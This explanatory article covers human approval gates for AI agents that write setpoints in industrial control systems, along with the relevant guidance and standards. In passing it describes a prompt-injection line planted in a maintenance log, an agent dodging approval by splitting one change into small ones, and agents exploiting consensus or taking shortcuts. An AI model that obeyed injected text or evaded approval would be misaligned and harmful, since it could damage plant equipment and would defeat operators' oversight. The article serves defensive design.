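# Human confirmation of AI agents' commands in industrial control systems

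## How an AI agent's command reaches physical equipment

Industrial control systems run the equipment in refineries, power stations, waterworks and factories. They measure pressures, levels and temperatures, and operate valves, pumps and breakers in response. They are the main kind of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical processes. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model, today usually a large language model, to choose actions and carry them out by calling tools, which are functions in other programs. If one of those tools can write to a control system, the agent can change a pressure target, open a breaker or alter a chemical dose. Human confirmation means that such a command is held until a person approves it, unless a person has already given permission for it.

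### The parts of a control system

The smallest working unit of an industrial control system is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop as a sensor, a controller and an actuator. The sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller, which compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and computes an output. The actuator, such as a control valve or a motor, turns the output into a physical change, which the sensor then registers. Loops run continuously, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. NIST notes that people may be unable to keep up reliably, so machines run the fast loops.

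The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs instructions written by the plant's engineers. Operators watch the process and change setpoints through a human-machine interface (HMI), the display in the control room. A supervisory system usually connects the display to the local controllers. Pipelines, power grids and water networks use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), which gathers readings from scattered sites and sends commands back to them. Refineries and chemical plants, where the equipment is all on one site, more often use a distributed control system (DCS).

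Some hazardous processes also have a safety instrumented system (SIS), which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. It normally has its own sensors, logic and shutoff valves, so a fault in the ordinary controller does not disable it.

Engineers use the Purdue model to sort this equipment into layers. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published with agencies from six other countries.

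| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operator displays | Early signs of equipment trouble, alerts to operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems, data archives | Maintenance prediction, recommendations to operators |
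| 4 and 5: enterprise | Business IT | Workflow optimisation with agents and language models, analysis of OT and IT data |

CISA describes predictive models as typical of levels 0 to 3, and language models as typically working at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. An agent that issues control commands departs from this pattern because its model may run in an office network or a cloud data centre, but its output affects physical equipment at level 0.

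### One setpoint change, step by step

In one example, a control loop labeled PIC-101 in the plant's records uses a valve to hold a steam header, a large pipe that feeds several machines, at 8.0 bar. An agent assigned to keep the machines supplied reads the recent pressure data and an operator's note about a slow dryer. Its model then generates a tool call, which does not yet change anything outside a computer's memory. The call is a short structured text containing a function name (`write_setpoint`) and its arguments (`PIC-101`, `8.4`).

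The agent's software sends the call to a gateway, a program or device that stands between IT networks and the control network. The gateway checks the agent's credentials and looks up PIC-101 in a table to find the PLC's address, the memory register that holds this setpoint, and a scaling factor. Many controllers store such values as whole numbers. This PLC stores the setpoint in hundredths of a bar, so 8.4 becomes 840.

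Next, the gateway encodes the number in an industrial protocol, the message format that controllers use. Modbus, a standard protocol that NIST mentions, is a simple example. The request consists of the device's address, a function code (6 means "write a single register"), the register's number and the value 840. The PLC stores the value and returns a copy of the request. The copy confirms that the register changed but contains no information about the steam.

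On its next cycle the PLC computes the error *e*, the setpoint minus the measured pressure: 8.4 − 8.0 = 0.4 bar. A common rule for the valve opening *u* is

*u* = *u*₀ + *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t*

where *u*₀ is the opening before the change, *K*ₚ fixes the immediate response, and *K*ᵢ fixes how quickly the controller goes on adjusting while an error remains. With *u*₀ at 50% and *K*ₚ at 10 percentage points per bar, the target opening jumps to 54%. The PLC sends this to the valve as an electric current, about 12.6 milliamps on the usual scale of 4 to 20, and the valve moves. More steam enters the header, and the integral term keeps correcting until the sensor reads 8.4.

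In many plants the gateway would instead write to the SCADA or DCS server, which passes the setpoint down. The route affects how soon the operator sees the change. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as example intervals for a SCADA centre to poll its field devices. If the agent writes straight to the PLC and the display relies on a 60-second poll, the new setpoint may not appear on the screen until most of a minute after the valve has moved.

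The PLC itself does little to block an unwanted command. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026), written by engineers at a firm that builds control systems, describes older OT hardware as having limited authentication and no encryption because its designers assumed isolated networks. A basic Modbus request has no field identifying the person or program behind it, so the PLC receives the same request whether an agent or an operator issues a write command.

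### Why a correctly formed command can be wrong

A command can pass every check on that route and still be a mistake. The credentials were valid, the loop exists, and the value 8.4 is numeric and may well lie within the range the gateway allows. But suppose fitters installed a temporary heat exchanger that morning, rated for 8.2 bar, and the only record of it is a paper permit in the control room. The setpoint could damage the exchanger without tripping the SIS on this header, which acts only at 10 bar, a limit engineers set for the permanent equipment.

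Mistakes can also occur in the translation. If the gateway's table has the scaling in hundredths but the PLC reads the register in tenths, 8.4 bar is sent as 840 and read as 84 bar. A range check inside the controller would catch an error that large. It would probably miss a mix-up between gauge and absolute pressure, which differ by about 1 bar, or a write to the neighbouring loop PIC-110, where 8.4 bar is an ordinary value. Modbus can't be used to detect these errors because it carries a register number and a value but no information about what either stands for.

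The agent can also respond correctly to inaccurate data. If a drifting sensor reads 7.6 bar when the header is at 8.0, an agent will raise the pressure unnecessarily, as a person would. NIST lists inaccurate information sent to operators among the incidents an OT system may face, sometimes sent deliberately to provoke a harmful action, and there is no reason to think an agent couldn't be deceived in the same way. Sometimes the cause lies outside the data. Krans and Idzikowski give the example of a changed welder on a production line whose electrical noise occasionally makes a separate machine fault. An agent that sees only the second machine's data could adjust that machine for weeks. In the steam example, the dryer may be slow because someone left a hand valve half shut, and raising the header to 8.4 bar would only hide the problem.

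### How an agent differs from fixed automation

A programmable logic controller (PLC) moves valves all day without anyone's approval, and few people would want to confirm each movement. The argument for treating an AI agent differently is based on how it produces its commands.

Fixed automation follows rules that engineers wrote and tested before start-up. These rules are usually written in ladder logic, a notation modelled on relay circuits. CISA classes ladder logic and some safety instrumented systems as automation without machine learning. Given the same inputs and internal state, a ladder logic program produces the same output, and an engineer can read it to find out why. The program can be badly written, but a test that finds a fault once will find it again.

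Developers usually build randomness into language models, as CISA explains, so the same input does not always produce the same response. An agent that proposed 8.2 bar in a test may propose 8.4 bar in operation. Engineers can often reduce the randomness, which makes the output more repeatable but not more correct. Even then, a small change in the wording of a log entry can lead to a different action.

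Language models can also invent facts, such as a pressure rating, a loop name or a past operating practice that appears in no document, and state them as fluently as true ones. If a model invents a loop name, the gateway's lookup will probably fail and no harm will follow. An invented pressure rating is more dangerous because the model uses it to choose a number, and that number looks normal.

An attacker can also hide instructions in text that the agent reads. A language model receives its task and this text as a single stream, with no reliable barrier between them. Someone who can write to a maintenance log could add a line telling the agent to raise PIC-101 to 9.5 bar before the end of the shift, and the model may treat that line as part of its task. This attack is called prompt injection, and CISA lists it among the cybersecurity risks specific to AI. The resulting command would reach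 the gateway with valid credentials and use a permitted tool, because it comes from the agent itself.

CISA suggests error-checking to keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds. This would catch a command for 84 bar, but it is much less likely to catch one for 8.4 bar when that normally acceptable pressure is unsafe because a temporary heat exchanger is in use. A person who knows about the exchanger might stop that command.

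### The confirmation gate and its three forms

A confirmation gate is a mechanism that stops an agent's control command from taking effect until a human decision or a valid human grant releases it. A control command is any request that changes the state of the process or of a device governing it, so reading a pressure does not count. A command that has been submitted but not yet released is a held command. The gate has to act before the write reaches the PLC, because the PLC responds on its next cycle. It also has to tie the approval to the exact command that the person saw.

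*Confirmation in the operator's display* shows the held command on the screen the operator already uses, with buttons to approve or refuse it. This is in-band confirmation, whereas out-of-band confirmation uses a separate device or channel, such as a phone.

A *deliberation window* holds the command for a limited time so that an operator can examine it and approve or refuse it. The designer must also decide what happens if no one responds in time.

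A *supervised session* is a period with a fixed end in which the agent may issue a limited set of commands while a named operator watches and can stop it. The operator approves these commands once, at the start, and does not have to approve each one.

These names are not standardised, and the phrase "human in the loop" is too broad to replace them. NIST, for example, applies it to a monitoring system in which a person reads sensor values and acts on them, so there is no machine command to confirm.

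### Where the three forms stand on the levels of automation

The distinction between approving and vetoing a computer's action goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. It set out a ten-step scale from full human control to full automation, which Sheridan restated in nine steps for aviation readers in *Automation as alien* (2014). At level 4 of the nine-step version, the computer recommends one way to do the task. At level 5 it executes the recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows a restricted time for human veto prior to automatic execution", and at level 7 it acts and always informs the human.

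Confirmation in the display belongs at level 5. If the operator is on the telephone and never looks up, the header stays at 8.0 bar. A deliberation window is level 5 with a deadline if the command is cancelled when time runs out, but level 6 if the command is then released, in which case the header goes to 8.4 bar while the operator is still on the telephone. Strictly, a level 6 window counts as a confirmation gate only if someone with the authority to do so has agreed beforehand that silence releases the command. Its value also depends on whether the operator is free to attend to it. Sheridan raises this problem for air traffic controllers whom automation alerts to a possible collision, asking whether they will have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation and act.

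The supervised session fits the scale badly. Each command, taken alone, looks like level 7, since the agent acts and the operator finds out afterward. But the operator chose the commands and the end time, and is present with a stop button. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the scale for roughly this reason. He argues that a single line implies that more automation must mean less human control, and proposes a separate axis for each so that a design can aim for a high degree of both. Sheridan himself has warned against relying too heavily on the levels. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, quote him as saying that they were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". The levels are still useful for naming what happens when the operator does nothing.

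### Agents in plants in 2026

The available evidence suggests that most industrial agents do not yet issue control commands. Krans and Idzikowski, two practitioners, judged in July 2026 that most deployments were in the earliest phase of their maturity model, in which the agent monitors conditions and flags anomalies, and an operator decides what to do. They give no count of deployments. Their typical case is an agent that detects that a machine's failures correlate with its number of operating cycles and recommends scheduling maintenance by cycles instead of calendar time. They expect autonomy to come first in narrow processes where errors do little harm, and human oversight to persist in hazardous ones, partly because models that work well in the normal range can fail at physical extremes.

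Surveys give figures for industrial AI use, but mostly not for agents that send commands to equipment. In a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries, 61% of industrial organisations ran AI in live operations and 20% considered their deployments mature and fully scaled (RCR Wireless, 2026). Those figures cover AI of any kind. A July 2026 survey by the research firm Takepoint, sponsored and published by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, asked about agents specifically and found that 16.2% of respondents were piloting them and 5.0% had them in production. Its subject was OT cybersecurity, so these agents mostly watch networks for intruders.

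Timo Lindfors of the IT company Advania told the trade publication ETN that he knows of no Finnish OT site where AI changes the network without human approval. He said staff want to know what the AI intends to do, why, and at what risk before they either make the change themselves or let the AI make it. Letting the AI make the change after approval corresponds to level 5.

In an S&P Global survey, 27% of energy and utility respondents said that agentic AI was already integrated across their organisation, compared with 18% of the whole sample. About a quarter of the AI projects funded in the previous year aimed for full autonomy, in which the AI acts without human intervention. These answers cover whole companies, so an agent that handles invoices counts as much as one used in turbine operations. Still, they suggest that companies want more autonomy than they currently allow on the plant floor.

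None of these figures gives the number of agents that can write a setpoint today. That number may be higher than managers believe, because Krans and Idzikowski also report that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often with no rules about how those tools may interact with critical systems.

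## What official guidance and standards require

A company with no rules of its own for AI tools in the plant can look to guidance from national cybersecurity agencies, technical standards for control systems, and the European Union's AI Act. The agencies' guidance deals most directly with AI in plants, but it is voluntary. Standards are mandatory only when a contract or a regulator requires them. The AI Act is law, but its rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. As of October 2026, none of the texts described here requires a private plant owner to hold an AI agent's command until a person approves it.

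### The principles for AI in operational technology

CISA and its partner agencies published the most directly relevant guidance, a set of principles on AI in operational technology (OT), on 3 December 2025. The principles are for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, and they cover AI agents.

The agencies' main advice on commands is to limit AI's active control of OT when no human is in the loop. They cite safety and also latency, because an AI system may respond too slowly for a time-critical process. They don't call for a ban on such control or specify how much of it is too much.

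CISA's advice differs for passive and active AI. Passive AI makes recommendations, and CISA suggests putting these through the plant's existing change management process, in which engineers review and authorise alterations. Active AI influences control directly, and CISA urges caution with it because a problem can escalate before operators notice. An agent that emails a supervisor to suggest 8.4 bar for the steam header is passive, but it becomes active once it can change the setpoint itself by calling `write_setpoint`.

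CISA recommends adding points where a human can intervene when AI updates control logic. A safety threshold, an alternative sensor reading or a change of state could trigger one. On the steam header, the system might wait for a person when a change would take the pressure above 8.3 bar, when a second gauge disagrees with the first, or when the header goes from start-up to normal running. Strictly, control logic is the program inside the controller, and an agent that writes a setpoint of 8.4 bar changes only a value that the program uses. A plant has good reason to treat setpoints the same way, but doing so goes beyond CISA's wording.

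CISA is firmer about language models, concluding that because they can invent facts, they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Safety here means protecting people and property from the process. An agent that raised the SIS's 10-bar limit would clearly be making a safety decision. Moving the header to 8.4 bar is normally a production decision, but it becomes a safety decision while the temporary heat exchanger is connected. A plant therefore can't rely on the agent to recognise which of its own commands concern safety.

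It is less clear whether the advice applies when the model proposes a change and a person approves it. On an ordinary reading, the person has made the decision. But CISA also warns that false information from an AI can lead decision-makers into unsafe operating conditions. Approval offers little protection if the operator's only evidence is the agent's own explanation.

CISA also asks that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that the owner set performance and safety thresholds that trigger the change. Staff should add the AI's failure states and the steps for bypassing it to their safety and incident procedures. For the steam header, the simplest fallback is for the PLC to hold the last approved setpoint while the operator takes over. This works only if the operator can still run the header by hand. CISA lists the loss of manual skills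 as a risk of AI, and the practice operators get from staying involved as a benefit of human oversight.

Logs should record the AI's actions under an identity separate from those of users and other machines. If the agent used an operator's account, the log would attribute the agent's setpoint changes to the operator. The gateway or another system above the PLC has to make this record, because a basic Modbus request can't carry the sender's identity.

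CISA prefers designs that push data out of the OT network for an AI to analyse, without giving the AI persistent access to that network. This suits an agent that only studies pressure trends, but one that writes setpoints needs an inbound path. CISA offers little guidance on how to build that path, beyond requiring that new connections be approved and routed through the plant's existing buffer network.

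The agencies state that their document is voluntary and imposes no requirements. They also note that international technical standards for AI mostly concern IT, so an owner who wants more exact guidance will find few standards for OT. The principles include advice on testing in stages before production use, but they don't specify how to design an approval screen, how long a decision may take or who may approve commands.

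### The guidance on AI agents

Five months later, on 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents from six agencies in five countries: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published the lead text, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which covers approval in more detail than the December principles do. Its intended readers include critical infrastructure companies, but its subject is AI agents in IT environments, and it refers readers to the December principles for AI governance in OT. Neither text therefore gives a plant engineer much guidance on approving agents' commands in OT.

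The agencies recommend that no agent carry out a high-impact action without prior human approval. They call for review or approval checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as in system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. They recommend quarantining an agent's request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. For all other actions, they recommend a risk assessment that classifies them by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

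None of those examples is a control command, but the criteria apply fairly well to such commands. Reversibility needs the most care, because reversing a command may not reverse its physical effects. An administrator can often restore a deleted file from a backup. An operator can return PIC-101 to 8.0 bar within seconds, but that will not repair a heat exchanger that failed at 8.4 bar.

According to the guidance, system designers or operators should decide when an action needs approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. "Operators" means those who run the AI system, who may not be the people in the control room. In a plant, the process engineers might set the threshold for approval and the shift operators apply it. Whoever sets the threshold, an agent should not be able to bypass approval by labeling its own command "routine".

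The agencies suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions. For high-stakes actions, they also want human approval, however many agents agree. Extra agents add less protection than independent checks would, because agents that run on the same model or read the same drifting sensor can all agree on the same wrong pressure. The agencies describe a scenario in which other agents accept one agent's invented output as true, and they warn that a compromised agent could exploit a consensus mechanism.

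Besides approval, the agencies recommend that designers provide ways to monitor and interrupt a task while it runs, and to audit and reverse it afterward. In uncertain situations, the agent should by default stop and escalate to a human reviewer. This default favours cancelling a command when nobody answers the approval request, although the agencies do not discuss unanswered requests. In a plant, stopping is not always safe, because the held command might be the one that would relieve rising pressure.

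The guidance also covers permissions that remain valid after they are needed. In one scenario, a customer-support agent relies on authorisation decisions that it stored at start-up. An attacker who has compromised a connected tool uses those old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when they are needed and re-authenticating the agent before every privileged call. If one agent passes authority to another, the grant should have an expiry time and a recorded chain of delegation. For a control system, this advice weighs against giving an agent a permanent password to the gateway.

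They also ask organisations to assess regularly whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval. An agent might avoid approval, for example, by splitting one large change into ten small ones that each fall below the threshold for requiring it.

More fundamentally, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Read strictly, this rules out many of the control commands that a confirmation gate would handle, yet the agencies also give detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. They probably mean approval as a barrier for an agent that strays from low-risk work into something riskier, since they ask designers to prevent that. A company that plans from the start to have an agent propose high-impact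 commands is going against their advice, even if a person approves each one.

The Australian agency has since repeated the advice on approval. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to maintain human oversight and approval for high-impact or sensitive actions, and to begin with lower-risk uses before giving an agent more autonomy. On 11 August, in a notice that also addressed individuals, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended keeping a person in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do. The notice responded to an incident that the agency linked to agents taking unintended shortcuts to a goal. All of this is advice, and the May guidance states that its content is general and not legal advice.

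### What the zero trust guide adds

Two days before the agent guidance, five US departments and agencies released CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). Zero trust security continually checks the identity and context of users and devices, rather than trusting them automatically because of where they are on the network. The guide is mainly for US government organisations, though any owner of OT can use it. It has no advice on AI agents, and uses the word "agent" only for monitoring software installed on a computer.

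Several of CISA's recommendations would still affect how a plant connects an AI agent. CISA suggests granting privileged access only when someone needs it and only for a limited time, as operators already do to confine equipment vendors to agreed maintenance periods, and it recommends recording privileged sessions. It also describes read and write permissions for individual data points inside a PLC, which would let an agent read every pressure on the header but write only to PIC-101.

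CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable". Access controls must not jeopardise safety, so its guide calls for documented emergency procedures and, potentially, emergency accounts with short lifespans and strict auditing. A confirmation gate should not jeopardise safety either. It can hold the agent's commands for any length of time, but it should never delay an operator who needs to close the steam valve.

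CISA also calls for a formal review before any change to an OT system's configuration or zero trust policies. Engineers assess feasibility, safety and the effect on operations, a manager authorises the change, and staff take a full backup before and after it. Reviewing every small setpoint adjustment this way would be impractical, but the list of commands an agent may send could be reviewed, because it works as an access policy and rarely changes.

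### Dual approval and other rules older than AI agents

Industrial security standards have included human approval for more than a decade. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Industrial communication networks* (IEC 62443-3-3, August 2013 edition) sets out security requirements for control systems and sorts them into four security levels. These range from Level 1, for casual or accidental misuse, to Level 4, for attackers with large resources, strong motivation and specialist knowledge of control systems.

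SR 2.1, the requirement on enforcing authorisation, has an enhancement called dual approval. It requires the control system to support approval by two people for an action that could seriously affect the industrial process. Dual approval is required only at level 4. A system at level 3 needs a supervisor override, which lets a supervisor temporarily extend what a user may do. A system designed for level 2 needs neither.

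Even at level 4, the standard only requires the supplier to provide a dual-approval function, and the owner decides which actions use it. The standard advises against dual approval when staff must respond immediately to protect people or the environment, as in an emergency shutdown.

The 2013 text predates today's AI agents, so it leaves open whether an agent can count as one of the two parties. If an agent proposes a breaker operation, the sounder reading is that the agent is making a request that two people must approve. Counting the agent and one operator as two parties would defeat the rule's purpose, which is to prevent one person's mistake or bad intent from being enough to trigger the operation.

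Other parts of the standard apply to agents more directly, because an agent is a software process. From level 2, the control system must identify and authenticate software processes, and from level 3 it must identify each one uniquely. At level 2, an agent could therefore share an identity with other programs and still comply, although the December principles recommend a separate one. Also from level 2, the system must be able to refuse connections from untrusted networks unless someone in an assigned role approves them. If an agent runs in a cloud data centre, a person might have to approve its connection, but not the commands it then sends.

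IEC 62443 is not itself law, but regulators can refer to it, and companies usually encounter it as a condition in a purchase contract. Part of the series may gain more legal weight in Europe. According to iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026), a European committee has drafted an amendment that aligns Part 4-2, on individual components, with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. If the European Commission formally recognises the finished amendment, a manufacturer that follows it could presume that its product meets the legal requirements the amendment covers. The amendment would still regulate only the products and leave their use in the plant to the owner.

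NIST's 2023 OT security guide is more general and contains no rule for confirming an AI agent's commands. NIST wrote it for US federal agencies, but other organisations may use it voluntarily. Its most relevant advice is that owners should control access to OT strictly without hampering the interaction between people and machines, because a fast response in an emergency is critical. NIST's separate catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes approval by two authorised people as an option for privileged commands.

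Power companies in North America also have binding rules, the critical infrastructure protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which carry financial penalties. At the more important sites, utilities must be able to detect and cut off a vendor's active remote session. The standards regulate access to control systems but do not specify when a person must approve a command that an AI agent proposes.

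### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to a general legal duty. Its strictest operating requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

That category covers only part of industrial control. It could include an agent at a waterworks or a power station, but oil refineries, chemical plants and ordinary factories are not on the list. Other parts of the Act may still apply there if the AI is part of a product covered by EU safety law. PIC-101 might fall within the category in a district heating plant, but probably not in a paper mill.

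The agent must also count as a safety component, which is harder to settle. The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks seems to qualify, because a bad dose could harm the people who drink the water. However, the Act's introductory notes say that the safety components of critical infrastructure protect it directly but aren't necessary for it to function, and give water pressure monitoring as an example. A waterworks can't function properly without dosing, so a supplier could argue that the agent is an ordinary part of the process. The broad definition supports requiring oversight and has more legal weight than the notes, but the point is open to dispute.

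If the agent is high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

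The powers listed in Article 14 are mostly powers to intervene. A system that acts without asking for approval but lets the operator stop it afterward could satisfy much of the list. The article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators did not write a similar rule for critical infrastructure.

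However, Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a stop button comes too late for an agent that doses chlorine, because the water may have left the plant before anyone presses the button. Approval in advance may be the only effective oversight for that agent, while a stop button may be enough for one that trims a pump's speed by 1%.

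These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law in the EU's Digital Omnibus package, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety law. A system already in service when the duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly, so an agent installed in 2026 could remain outside Article 14 for years. After the start date, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

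### The requirements compared

None of these texts specifies how long a command may wait for confirmation, what should happen if nobody answers, or what an operator must see before approving, so the plant owner has to decide.

| Text | Legal force | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA and partners, principles for AI in OT (December 2025) | Voluntary | Limits on active AI control without a human; intervention points where AI updates control logic; no safety decisions by language models; fallback to conventional or manual control; a separate AI identity in logs | How much unsupervised control is acceptable; whether setpoints count as control logic; the form of approval |
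| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, guidance on AI agents (May 2026) | Voluntary; written for IT | Human approval before high-impact actions; a threshold set by designers or operators and never by the agent | Which control commands are high-impact; what to do when stopping is unsafe |
| CISA and US partners, zero trust in OT (April 2026) | Guidance, mainly for US government bodies | Time-limited privileged access; session recording; guaranteed emergency access | Anything specific to AI agents; the length of a session |
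| IEC 62443-3-3 (2013) | Voluntary unless a contract or regulator adopts it | Support for dual approval of actions with serious impact, at security level 4 only | Which actions qualify; how an AI agent's request counts |
| NIST SP 800-82 (2023) | Guidance for US federal agencies; voluntary for others | Strict access control that does not hamper operators | Whether and how to confirm an AI agent's commands |
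| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies to critical infrastructure uses from 2 December 2027 | Effective human oversight of high-risk AI, with the ability to override and stop it | Whether a given agent is a safety component; when oversight must mean approval in advance |

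## Deciding which commands need confirmation

Official guidance calls for approval before high-impact actions but leaves plant owners to work out which control commands count as high-impact. An agent at a small waterworks might be able to write to several hundred values. If every change needs approval, operators will spend their shifts clicking through trivial ones, but without any approvals, the equipment's own limits are the only protection against a bad command. Most plants will want to require approval for only some commands, so their engineers have to sort the commands in advance by what each could do to the process.

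### A procedure for sorting commands

None of the agencies prescribes a method, but their criteria combine well with the process hazard analysis, a document that most hazardous plants already have. To write one, a team goes through the plant section by section, asks what would happen if a flow stopped, doubled or ran backwards, and records the causes, consequences and safeguards.

Engineers should first list every command the agent could issue, which usually includes some that nobody wants it to issue. The agent's tools and credentials determine the list. A single function such as `write_setpoint` covers every loop in the gateway's table, and each loop accepts a range of values. The list should also include commands whose effects come later, such as changes to controller modes, alarm limits and tuning constants (the *K*ₚ and *K*ᵢ of the steam loop). If a tool can write any value to any register,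 nobody can finish the list, and the engineers should replace that tool with narrower ones before continuing.

For each command, the engineers then find the worst physical consequence in the hazard analysis. The analysis will mostly list equipment faults and operator mistakes as causes, but an agent can produce the same deviations, so the same consequences apply. An agent can also change a dozen control loops within a minute, a combination the original team may never have considered, so the engineers have to add such cases.

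Discounting a consequence because the SIS would prevent it makes nearly every command look harmless, and the plant ends up using its last line of defence routinely. It is also wrong for the steam header, where the SIS acts too late to protect the temporary heat exchanger. Discounting a consequence because it seems unlikely is risky too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include likelihood among their criteria, and engineers can estimate it for a pump or a valve from failure records. But few plants have comparable records for a language model that chooses setpoints, so a low estimate would be mostly guesswork.

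The engineers also need to know whether someone could undo the physical effect, and not just the setpoint, in time. Correction afterward can replace approval beforehand only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to correct < time to harm

The same chlorine dosing command may need approval at one waterworks but not at another, depending on whether the operator can correct a mistake before the water reaches customers. Suppose an analyser shows a wrong dose after 10 minutes, the operator needs 5 minutes to find the cause, and diverting the badly dosed water to waste takes another 15. A waterworks that stores treated water for four hours has enough time for these 30 minutes of work, but the command needs approval at one that pumps straight into the mains, with the first house 20 minutes away.

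The engineers use these answers to assign each command a class. The class should depend on the loop, the value and the state of the plant, because the same tool can send both harmless and dangerous commands. If they are unsure, the stricter class is the better starting point, since they can relax it later.

Someone also has to keep the list up to date. Krans and Idzikowski want companies to settle several questions before the technology outpaces their rules, including who is responsible for the boundary between what an agent recommends and what it does on its own. The engineers who maintain the hazard analysis are a natural choice, because a new pump or a temporary exchanger can require changes to both the analysis and the list.

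### Observe, adjust and state-change

*Consented and Attributable Agent Authority for Operational-Technology Control Actions* (Morrison, 2026) sorts agents' actions into three classes by their potential physical consequence: observe, adjust and state-change. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Such drafts expire after six months. The IETF lists the July version as an individual submission and has not endorsed it.

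Morrison and Whiteside (2026) issued a revision under the same title on 31 August. They kept the three classes and reported no interoperable implementations so far. They also asked for independent review by people with a background in OT, which they say the document needs most.

An *observe* action reads the state of the process. An *adjust* action makes a change within pre-approved limits, such as moving a setpoint inside an interlocked range. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. A *state-change* action has consequences for safety or reliability, such as operating a breaker, changing a mode or leaving an interlocked range.

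Each action carries a signed bundle of evidence, and its class determines what the bundle must contain.

| Evidence | Observe | Adjust | State-change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the agent | Required | Required | Required |
| Person or organisation the agent acts for | Optional | Required | Required |
| Permission naming the equipment, the action and an expiry time | Optional | Required | Required |
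| A person's approval of this exact command | Optional | Recommended; the plant may require it | Required |
| Record for later audit | Required | Required | Required |

The observe column applies only if a plant chooses to cover reads. For an adjust command, a permission replaces the confirmation. A person agrees beforehand to a type of change on a named piece of equipment, and the gate releases any command that the permission covers. For a state-change command, the gate must refuse every command that lacks a valid approval, and Morrison forbids lowering an action's class to avoid this requirement. The August revision adds that when nobody can determine a command's outcome, trying again counts as a new command, so a person has to decide again.

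The adjust class is safe only if something outside the agent enforces the range. If the range is only stated in the agent's instructions, a model that misreads a log entry can issue a command outside it, so adjust commands should then count as state-changes.

Morrison and Whiteside leave each plant to assign commands to classes based on its own hazard analysis, so their scheme complements the sorting procedure but can't replace it. Their only advice on assigning commands is to align the classes with the security levels of IEC 62443. This is hard to follow because those levels rank the attackers a system should withstand, while the classes rank physical consequences. Opening the wrong breaker causes the same blackout whether a skilled attacker or an agent acting by mistake sent the command.

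### Why safety functions never wait

The strictest rule in Morrison's draft is that no function that brings a process to a safe state or holds it there may depend on the confirmation gate. These functions include safety instrumented systems, emergency shutdowns, hardware interlocks and protective relays. Any safety action that the plant would take automatically must still work when every network and approval service is unreachable.

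A confirmation gate depends on credentials, a working network, a display and an attentive person. A fire or power failure can remove all four at once, just when the plant most needs to shut down. If a shutoff valve had to wait for confirmation, a fault in the gate would disable the valve. Morrison and Whiteside make this objection to a competing proposal, which would reject a command to a safety-related point when the agent's trust level is too low. They argue that this check makes the safety function unavailable whenever the identity system is failing.

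An emergency action is different from an agent's proposal to take one. The gate plays no part when the steam header reaches 10 bar and the SIS closes the valve by its own logic, or when an operator presses the emergency stop. But if the agent detects that the pressure is at 9 bar and rising and proposes to close the valve, that is an agent's command, and the gate should treat it as a state-change however urgent the agent's explanation. The August revision lists an emergency stop among the actions it was written for.

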